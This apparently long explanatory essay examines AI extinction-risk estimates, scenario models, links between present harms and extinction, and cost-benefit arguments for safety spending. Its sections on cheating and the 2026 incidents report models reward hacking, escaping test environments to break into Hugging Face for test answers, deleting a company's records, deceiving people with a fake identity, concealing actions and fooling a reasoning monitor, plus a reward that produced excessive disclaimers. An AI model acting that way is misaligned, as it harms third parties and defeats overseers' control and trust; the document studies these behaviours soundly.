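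Misstating the period a forecast covers can badly distort the estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed Hubinger's 10% "within the next decade" to 10% by 2030, which more than doubles the yearly rate. Converting a forecast to a single yearly rate also hides changes over time. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Read as one forecast, these imply a risk of about 1 in 8 million a year in the 2020s and 1 in 14,000 a year after 2050. A government that looked only at the first rate would see little reason to act. Hubinger expects much of the danger within ten years, which an average over a century would hide.

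Some sceptics in the 2023 study thought extinction very unlikely but didn't regard their own estimates as low for practical purposes. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Whether anyone can know the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. They considered three ways of arriving at a probability and thought none worked for extinction from AI.

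Induction means estimating a risk from how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with house fires. The set of similar events is called a reference class. No past event is much like the arrival of superintelligence, and different reference classes give very different estimates. Counting species that met a cleverer competitor gives a high figure, while counting inventions that people feared would end the world gives zero. The two groups in the 2023 study had made roughly these two choices before they looked at any evidence about AI.

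Deduction means calculating the probability from an accepted theory. Astronomers can do this for an asteroid impact because they know the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals an advanced AI system will have, or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves subjective judgement, which can be trusted when there is a long record to check, as with weather forecasts. Superforecasters also have good records, but mostly on questions about the next year or two and on events that aren't extremely rare. A record of forecasting rare events takes a very long time to build. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters whose true chance is 1%. After 100 of these forecasts, there is a 37% chance that no disaster has happened and the error hasn't shown. It would take about 300 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. Narayanan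 and Kapoor, quoted by Shendruk, conclude that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and objects that the median of many hunches is still a hunch.

This criticism is very damaging to anyone who treats 5% as a measurement. Grace and colleagues conceded that AI researchers had not shown that they could forecast accurately, and the tournament did not establish whose long-term estimates to believe. But the criticism applies equally to people who are confident that the risk is negligible, since they have no reference class, theory or record either. If nobody can distinguish 0.1% from 10%, a government has no grounds for acting as if the risk were zero.

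Defenders of numerical estimates add that a government can't avoid relying on one, because it has to decide how to spend its money. Suppose the US government normally spends up to $10 million to prevent one American death, and it turns down a $1 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. The refusal is consistent with its usual spending only if the programme would save fewer than 100 American lives on average. With a population of about 340 million, the government is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 340,000. Stating that estimate explicitly would at least let other people challenge it.

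This reply is sound when officials know what a programme would do, but they often don't. A government might turn a programme down because it doubts the research would work or fears it would speed up dangerous development, and then the refusal reveals very little about how likely the government thinks extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in this way. The reply also assumes that the government should treat all expected deaths alike. Still, it shows why refusing to estimate isn't a neutral position. For a measure whose effects are fairly well understood, a government can ask how high the risk would have to be to justify the cost, and then whether it can honestly say that the risk is lower.

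When asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, the tournament's superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed widely about how likely it was to cause extinction. At the end of the tournament, they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far, and superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear risks than to AI. They seem to have thought that AI was receiving too little money at the time, which they could believe without thinking extinction was likely.

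### Reasoning from scenarios

Some researchers break the question into parts instead of guessing a single number. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), starts with four ways that humanity could survive. In the first, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"). In the second, humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). In the third, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity ("alignment"). In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy them ("oversight").

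Humanity is destroyed only if every one of these fails, so the method multiplies four probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier ways of surviving have already failed. A moderate optimist who gives each a 50% chance of success gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The paper works through several other characters:

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
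|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine at each stage and by a factor of 6,561 in their final estimates. This helps explain how sensible people can reach such different estimates, since moderate disagreements in the same direction multiply across the stages.

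Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least 5%. To get below that figure, someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work. They doubt that anyone is entitled to so much confidence, arguing that a ban would need the whole world's agreement, that AI would compete with us for resources, and that no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable. But confidence just above 75% is not extreme, and multiplying the probabilities provides no evidence for or against it. A reader who finds it reasonable can accept the method and still put the risk below 5%.

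Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's figure can't be compared directly with Hubinger's ten-year estimate, because they consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as literal extinction. They don't claim that the risk is spread evenly over that time, but if it were, a 5% risk over 3,000 years would be about 1 in 58,000 a year, lower than the superforecasters' rate.

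The method probably overstates the risk, because people might survive in a way that isn't on the list. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed this out and suggested that well-behaved AI systems might keep dangerous ones in check. A fifth way of surviving with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their estimate is in principle an upper bound. They doubted that it was much too high, just as a list of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter probably covers most of the reasons a friend might not turn up. But we know much less about how a species survives superintelligence than about why people miss parties.

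Estimates that start from a particular disaster tend to be too low, because they leave out other routes to disaster. In 2022, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the chances that, by 2070, people could build AI capable of advanced planning (65%), that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions would be much harder to build (40%), and that some of these systems would then seek power in ways that did over $1 trillion of damage (65%). The result was about 14%, and further steps reduced it to about 5% for an existential catastrophe. If his inputs are right, 5% is a lower bound on the total risk.

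RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines physical ways AI could kill everyone, but gives no probability that it will happen. Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that his team had doubted such forecasts would help policymakers. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, instead worked through the details of each method. For example, even if AI aimed nuclear weapons at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

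Work like this can improve one of the numbers in the multiplication. Someone who gives a 20% chance of a hostile AI takeover might have assumed that extinction was certain to follow. If they conclude from RAND's study that AI would manage to kill everyone only one time in ten, their estimate of extinction falls from 20% to 2%. The study can't support a figure close to zero, because the team found possible routes to extinction, and a superintelligence might invent others. The estimate also depends on how extinction is defined. An attack that left 4,000 people alive would have counted as extinction in the 2022 tournament, but Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could revive the species.

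### What would narrow the range

Better survey questions would be an inexpensive first step. Researchers could ask about literal extinction separately from disempowerment, set a fixed period, and request answers in both odds and percentages. They could also ask people to assume a particular rate of AI progress. These changes would show how much respondents actually disagree, though they wouldn't reveal the true probability of extinction.

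The 2023 study asked people what evidence by 2030 would change their minds. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems, since theoretical arguments had not persuaded them. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding being shut down. A negative answer would have reassured the worried group. After the break-outs of 2026, that reassurance will be harder to get, and the sceptics have seen at least part of what they asked for. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the break-outs have changed their minds.

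The institute expected even a clear answer to that question to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty. For at least half of the people in each group, the study found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, such a question might have a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, still far below the worried group's 20%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%.

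Evidence about particular steps may help more. Researchers can test whether methods that align today's models still work on stronger ones, and whether monitors catch agents that try to hide. Biologists and engineers can extend RAND's work by checking whether good defences would block each route to human extinction. Most of the tournament's next questions will not have answers until 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, governments will have to make their most important decisions while the estimates still differ this much.

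## How extinction risk relates to harms happening now

The background-threat argument assumes that whatever might one day cause extinction already does smaller harm today. This may be true of some harms and false of others, because a present harm can be connected with extinction in at least four ways:

| Relation | A harm happening now | What would show the relation to be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | A coding assistant cheats on a task and reports success | Developers remove the cause of the cheating, and stronger models are as dangerous as before |
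| Early warning | An AI agent breaks into a real company during a test | Break-ins become more or less common with no change in how hard strong models are to control |
| Contributing step | AI-written disinformation makes people distrust health advice | An engineered pandemic would be just as deadly without the disinformation |
| Competition for attention | AI companies train models on artists' work without permission | Concern and money for artists hold up as concern about extinction grows |

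The best remedy depends on how a present harm relates to extinction risk. If the two share a cause, only a measure that addresses the cause reduces both. If the present harm is just an early warning of extinction risk, stopping it doesn't reduce that risk, but if it contributes to the risk, stopping it does so directly. And if the two only compete for attention, work on one does nothing about the other and may take money from it.

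### Cheating as a shared cause

AI companies train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding success. Sometimes a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one of its models after seeing signs of reward hacking, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A reward meant to encourage honesty had taught the model to add excessive disclaimers.

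To see where such flaws could lead, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models behaved much less badly.

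That comparison makes this the best available evidence that a mundane fault and a frightening one can have the same cause. However, the experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training explains all misbehaviour. A model that attacks computers to get a high score is also many steps from killing everyone.

### Present AI as a risk factor

Some harms might make a catastrophe more likely without resembling one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more probable or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which probably wouldn't itself end humanity but could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent worse ones.

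The size of a risk factor depends on how likely it is and how much difference it makes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3% with a war and 1% without. The total risk is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%

Preventing the war would bring the risk down to 1%, so the war accounts for more than a quarter of it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI that already existed in 2022 could act in this way. In their clearest example, politicians believe that a rival country is overtaking theirs in AI. This belief can create the sense of an arms race whether or not it is true. Governments in a race cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest more in autonomous weapons. They may also neglect other dangers and become more likely to fight. A race between a government and a large company could lead to similar corner-cutting,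 although it probably wouldn't end in war.

Much of this was conjecture in 2022, but the first steps are now easy to observe, for example in President Trump's worry about losing the race with China. The later steps, from a race to a war and from a war to a catastrophe, are as uncertain as they were then. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out most of the ways AI might reduce existential risk, such as by helping governments coordinate, so we can't tell from their paper whether present AI makes the world more dangerous on balance.

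### Harms that accumulate

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his worries about extinction were different from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that the two kinds of worry can be separated so sharply. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

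On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is sudden and huge, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Ord, for example, writes of "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions that people rely on, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses from automation. Each might be serious and local, but together they could damage elections, markets and people's trust in one another.

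Weakening a society could make it much more likely to collapse, even if shocks become no more frequent. Suppose a healthy society would collapse only under a shock so large that it comes once in 1,000 years on average, while a weakened one would collapse under a shock that comes once in 100 years. The chance of collapse within a century would then rise from about 10% to about 63%.

If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, the probability of extinction depends on what happens with other harms, such as discrimination. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher could put the two in different cells of a risk matrix and ask how much effort each deserved, but the cells would not be independent. A government that tolerated a hundred disruptions, each acceptable by itself, could end up accepting a collapse it never considered. Money spent on present harms would also help prevent extinction, at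 least when it went to the harms that weaken society most.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has some gaps. She leaves it to others to locate the critical threshold, so a government can't use her paper to work out how close it is. Societies also repair themselves, as when a scandal leads to a new law, and disruptions accumulate only if they arrive faster than the repairs. If AI harms grew for ten years in a country while its elections, courts and hospitals worked as well as ever, that would be good evidence against the hypothesis.

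Michael Vermeer's work at RAND also suggests a large gap between collapse and extinction. Failing banks and distrusted governments wouldn't kill the last few thousand people. Extinction would require a final shock, something like a series of engineered pandemics, with the earlier damage preventing an effective response. So the accumulative hypothesis is a better argument for existential risk in the broad sense than for extinction.

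### Harms that interact

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales has a related model. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks it into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and the combined damage will amount to an existential catastrophe or bring one about. If H stands for the amount of harm, the middle claim is that

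H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone)

Suppose that a disease made with AI's help would kill a million people, and that AI-written disinformation about medicine would kill 10,000 people in a normal year. If the disinformation led enough people to refuse a vaccine for the disease, the two together might kill three million. An official who assessed them separately would miss almost two-thirds of the deaths.

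Bales's list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment. For a sense of scale, he cites the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. He doesn't claim that a crisis in which these harms interact is likely. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who look for any way a mission could fail that is plausible enough to be worth preventing. He therefore concentrates on the bad cases and sets aside possibilities such as AI helping defenders of computer systems more than attackers.

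Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to keep up, and that AI agents won't pursue innocent-looking goals by radically unexpected means. These assumptions separate his model from stories about superintelligence, but they look weaker in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, people have little time to keep up, and some agents have already broken into a company to find the answers to a test. Bales also called language models' hacking abilities "rudimentary" in February 2025, though he warned that his account would date quickly. If one harm on the list can grow that much in eighteen months, governments may have less time than he supposed to deal with combinations of these harms.

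### Whether the incidents of 2026 were precursors

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Several of its models had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. They escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and that observers called this the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared.

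Other disclosures followed within weeks. ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026) points out that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the models already had access to the internet:

| Who disclosed it | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a closed test | Entered Hugging Face's systems to find test answers |
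| Anthropic | A testing partner left access open by mistake | Entered outside systems in four incidents; in one, deleted a real company's records |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed access on purpose | Acted beyond the test's limits; Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs |
| Meta | The model got access by mistake | Hacked another company |

In accident research, a precursor is an event that could have been part of a disaster. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors broadly as the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so engineers can learn from them before anyone dies. For example, investigators found that near misses had preceded the crash of a Concorde airliner in 2000.

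In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the nuclear safety consultant Corcoran (2004) defines a precursor more narrowly, as an event with some, but not all, of the ingredients of something worse. For example, when a driver runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody, every ingredient of a crash is present except the other car. Corcoran therefore wants investigators to ask what kept the event from being worse.

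Hugging Face's own security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intruders. The damage was also limited because the models were only trying to get test answers, and because the target wasn't a hospital or a power grid, where Booth notes that similar behaviour could have done much more harm. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone and none tried to hide what it had done. But British officials reported that in their test, Mythos 5 used a fake identity to deceive people and tried to conceal its actions.

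By Corcoran's definition, the incidents are clearly precursors of a serious cyberattack by an AI agent that nobody directed. Few of the ingredients for such an attack were missing, and some were missing only by luck. It is much harder to establish that the incidents are precursors of extinction. None involved the further steps that Vermeer thinks extinction would require, such as an AI adopting extinction as a goal, although deceiving a few people might count as a start on recruiting helpers.

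The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* measures how close an event came to disaster by calculating how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a reactor has three independent safety systems, each of which fails one time in 100 when needed. All three would fail together one time in a million. If inspectors discover that one was broken, the chance that the other two would also have failed when needed was one in 10,000. The commission counts a fault as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. That threshold is low enough to include a 96-day outage of an emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

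Nobody can do this calculation for extinction from AI. It requires a list of the remaining barriers and a failure rate for each, and the barriers must either be independent or fail together in ways engineers understand. The barriers to an AI takeover also depend on how capable the AI is, which keeps changing. The National Academy of Engineering warned that in new or immature technologies it may be impossible even to define precisely which events to report as precursors.

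Corcoran offers some support for the background-threat argument. In his experience, small deviations usually have the same causes as serious accidents, and each level of severity is about ten times rarer than the one below it. But some small harms have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a falling rate of personal injuries. Slips and falls have little to do with flammable liquid building up in a tower, so the injury rate didn't reflect the risk of an explosion. Anyone who treats an AI harm as a precursor has to show which of the disaster's causes it shares.

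### The case that these were security failures

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks the Hugging Face break-in was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". His *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that the basic rules of cybersecurity, which are about thirty years old, still decide how such events turn out, and that Anthropic's disclosure carried the same lesson. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the incidents were concerning "but not in a science fiction-y way". The companies had told the models to attack things and hadn't contained them securely enough. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mostly agree.

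John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is even less alarmed. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), he notes that the abilities that let models attack computers also help people defend them, and that OpenAI's investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. In the same report, Nate Soares calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says people should stop making the models smarter.

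Anthropic started close to McKerchar's view and moved away from it. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, as the testers had told them. In September it withdrew this explanation after looking more closely at whether the models' reasoning fitted the evidence they had. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that real people could be harmed, the model acknowledged this more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

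The British test is the best evidence that weak containment alone doesn't explain such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did then. Mythos 5 didn't have to break out of anything to get online, yet it still went beyond the intended limits in about a fifth of its runs. Sealing off the test would have prevented the damage, but it wouldn't have changed the model's tendency to exceed those limits.

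Anthropic checked whether a new monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning to look for reckless behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It would not have, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. This finding matters more for extinction risk than the break-ins themselves, because a single fault defeated both the model's own restraint and one of the safeguards against it. Other safeguards would have worked, including those Anthropic ships with its public models.

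Some of Anthropic's findings also support the view that the problem is manageable. In simulated versions of the incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The company considers the faults more severe than those it had seen before, but of a familiar kind. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task.

The security reading and the precursor reading are compatible. A precursor is an event that had some of the ingredients of a disaster, and poor containment can be one of them. The seals that failed on *Challenger* had an ordinary engineering fault, but their earlier failures were still precursors. The security reading does undermine the idea that AI has already begun to pursue its own aims against people. The incidents don't support that idea, but they also give little reason to expect a more capable model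 to behave better on a more dangerous task.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics such as *Nature*'s editors have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI causes now. They could mean that it makes people worry less about those harms, or that it diverts money and legislation from them. The evidence on public concern is much better than the evidence on budgets.

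Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments published in PNAS in 2025, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which were the greater concern throughout.

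This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But reading a few headlines isn't like following the news for months, and people filling in a questionnaire can worry about both problems, while an editor with limited front-page space or a committee with limited time has to choose between them.

Internet searches give a rougher picture of how people's attention changes over time. Someone who works on AI governance and is closer to the extinction camp analyzed Google data from January 2022 to late 2023 and found that interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most other AI topics. But when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varied, interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same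 amount. The effects are small, and other news could explain them.

The same analysis also considered laws and money. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources, called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI summit a few days later better supports her warning, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with such problems.

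Charities didn't stop funding work on AI's present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. However, foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows how much they would have given if the extinction statement had never appeared. These figures therefore show only that funding didn't suddenly collapse.

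Research before 2024 shows no sign that extinction had become the dominant topic either. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar examined 383 peer-reviewed papers published by November 1, 2023, and very few dealt with extinction. Kasirzadeh reports that the rest concentrated on engineering problems and cybersecurity. However, the review counted papers rather than funding, and a few projects can absorb a lot of money. It also left out blog posts and company reports, where much of the work on extinction appears.

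Money for preventing extinction may not come from work on present harms. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its defences were falling behind, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. The shift mainly took resources from the company's products. A government with a fixed budget for regulating AI would face a more direct choice between extinction risk and present harms. A study of whether extinction risk distracts from present harms most needs to measure the effect on such budgets.

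### Where the remedies overlap and where they part

Security is the clearest example of a measure that reduces both present harms and extinction risk. Isolating AI agents during tests protects companies like Hugging Face today and would make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape. Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to check that it is off before every test. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted limits.

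Incident reporting also helps with both extinction risk and current harms. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, with an agreed way to classify causes. Its designers would have to decide how serious an event must be before a company reports it. A low threshold could swamp the system with false alarms, while a high one could miss events that nobody had anticipated. Since AI is so new, it makes sense to start with a low threshold. Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders should be involved, because its first search missed one of its four incidents, which was found while the company was collecting records to share with the evaluators at METR.

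Testing helps address both present harms and extinction risk if the tests resemble the situations in which models misbehave. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. It has now added such exercises. The results are useful to a hospital checking whether an agent could damage its records, and to researchers studying whether stronger models will stay within limits.

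Bias is different because people can detect and correct it without learning anything about whether an AI agent would resist being switched off. For example, an employer can compare a recruitment program's decisions across groups to find out whether it rejects qualified women. A superintelligence that treated every group equally could also still kill everyone. Bias and extinction risk can both arise when a system does well on the wrong measure, as the hospital algorithm based on past spending did. But the hospital can choose a better measure of need, and there is no similarly simple replacement for the aims of a highly capable agent.

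Reducing extinction risk can conflict with protecting jobs. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is safer than one that doesn't, but it is also a better replacement for the owner's staff. Progress in making AI controllable could therefore speed up job losses. Bales would add that mass unemployment might interact with other harms, for instance if angry voters stopped trusting the institutions that have to manage a crisis. Governments therefore have a reason to monitor unemployment, but retraining and unemployment benefits will not stop an AI agent from breaking into a power grid, so a government that wants to protect workers and prevent extinction will have to fund separate measures for each.

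## What cost-benefit analysis says about a chance of extinction

Timothy Gowers's figure of more than eight million lives saved comes from multiplying the world's population, about 8.2 billion, by a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction. But he wrote of reducing the probability "by 0.1%", which could also mean by a thousandth of the current risk. On that reading, the reduction would save 820,000 lives in expectation if the risk is now 10%, and 82,000 if it is 1%. Any of these would be a remarkable return for a small research institute, and none of the figures includes people not yet born.

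The multiplication leaves out the cost. A government also has to decide how much money a small cut in everyone's risk of death is worth.

### The price of a small risk

Regulators have to decide how much a lower risk of death is worth whenever they consider a new rule on car brakes or air pollution. They use the value of a statistical life. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or by looking at what people do pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total and avoid one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use figures close to this.

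At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's income in the United States, where average output per person is about $86,000 a year. But the payment would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, and people could spread it over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, paying between 6% and 12% of their income each year.

Each percentage point of extinction risk removed is worth $34 trillion across all 340 million Americans. Spending 1% of American GDP on safety every year for a decade would cost about $3.1 trillion, so it would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. It is much harder to estimate whether the spending would lower the risk that much than to estimate what the reduction would be worth.

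### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones tried to include both. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines people who divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years. AI then either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The risk that remains after they spend x on safety is

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α determines how quickly spending works. Each extra dollar removes a little less risk than the one before. Jones chose a baseline value for each variable and then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from a range:

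| Variable | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

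The effectiveness of spending matters as much as the probability of extinction because the model multiplies them. Someone who thinks money could remove a twentieth of a 10% risk has the same reason to spend as someone who thinks it could remove half of a 1% risk, because both expect spending to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point.

With the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The average over all the simulations is 8.1%, but in about a third of them the best level is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, the best level also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

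These percentages look too high by Jones's own reckoning. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that value, and would remove only two-thirds of that risk. This is probably because the equations use mismatched units, measuring spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of a life in single years of consumption.

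With the units matched, the first dollar of safety spending at baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the best level reaches 15.8% of GDP when the risk is 10%, roughly the probability Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton have suggested. So the model still supports very large spending at the probabilities that worry people inside the laboratories. At 1%, whether spending is worthwhile depends on how effectively it reduces the risk.

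Nobody knows how well spending on AI safety works. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questioned Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected. People knew then what they were giving up and whom it might save, but it is less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve. Lashkari also doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace.

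The small size of the AI alignment field also limits how fast it can absorb money. By one estimate, about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. One percent of American GDP would have given each of them more than $700 million a year. The field has grown since, but most of such a budget would still have to go to things other than researchers' salaries, such as computing power, security, or compensation for companies that slow down.

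Jones's curve may understate what small budgets can achieve. He set it by guessing what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, and that guess is weak evidence about the first billion dollars. The cheapest precautions, such as cutting off internet access during dangerous tests, may remove far more risk per dollar than the curve implies. In January 2026, Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a tax on the chips used to train AI could pay for safety research. A government could fund that research first and learn how effective the spending was before deciding whether to spend close to 1% of GDP.

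### What American agencies could already justify

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley don't need a curve because they assess a list of particular programmes. They consider catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI that would kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

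Their list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value it as a cautious federal agency would:

1. A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would kill an American with a probability of 5/9, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
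2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
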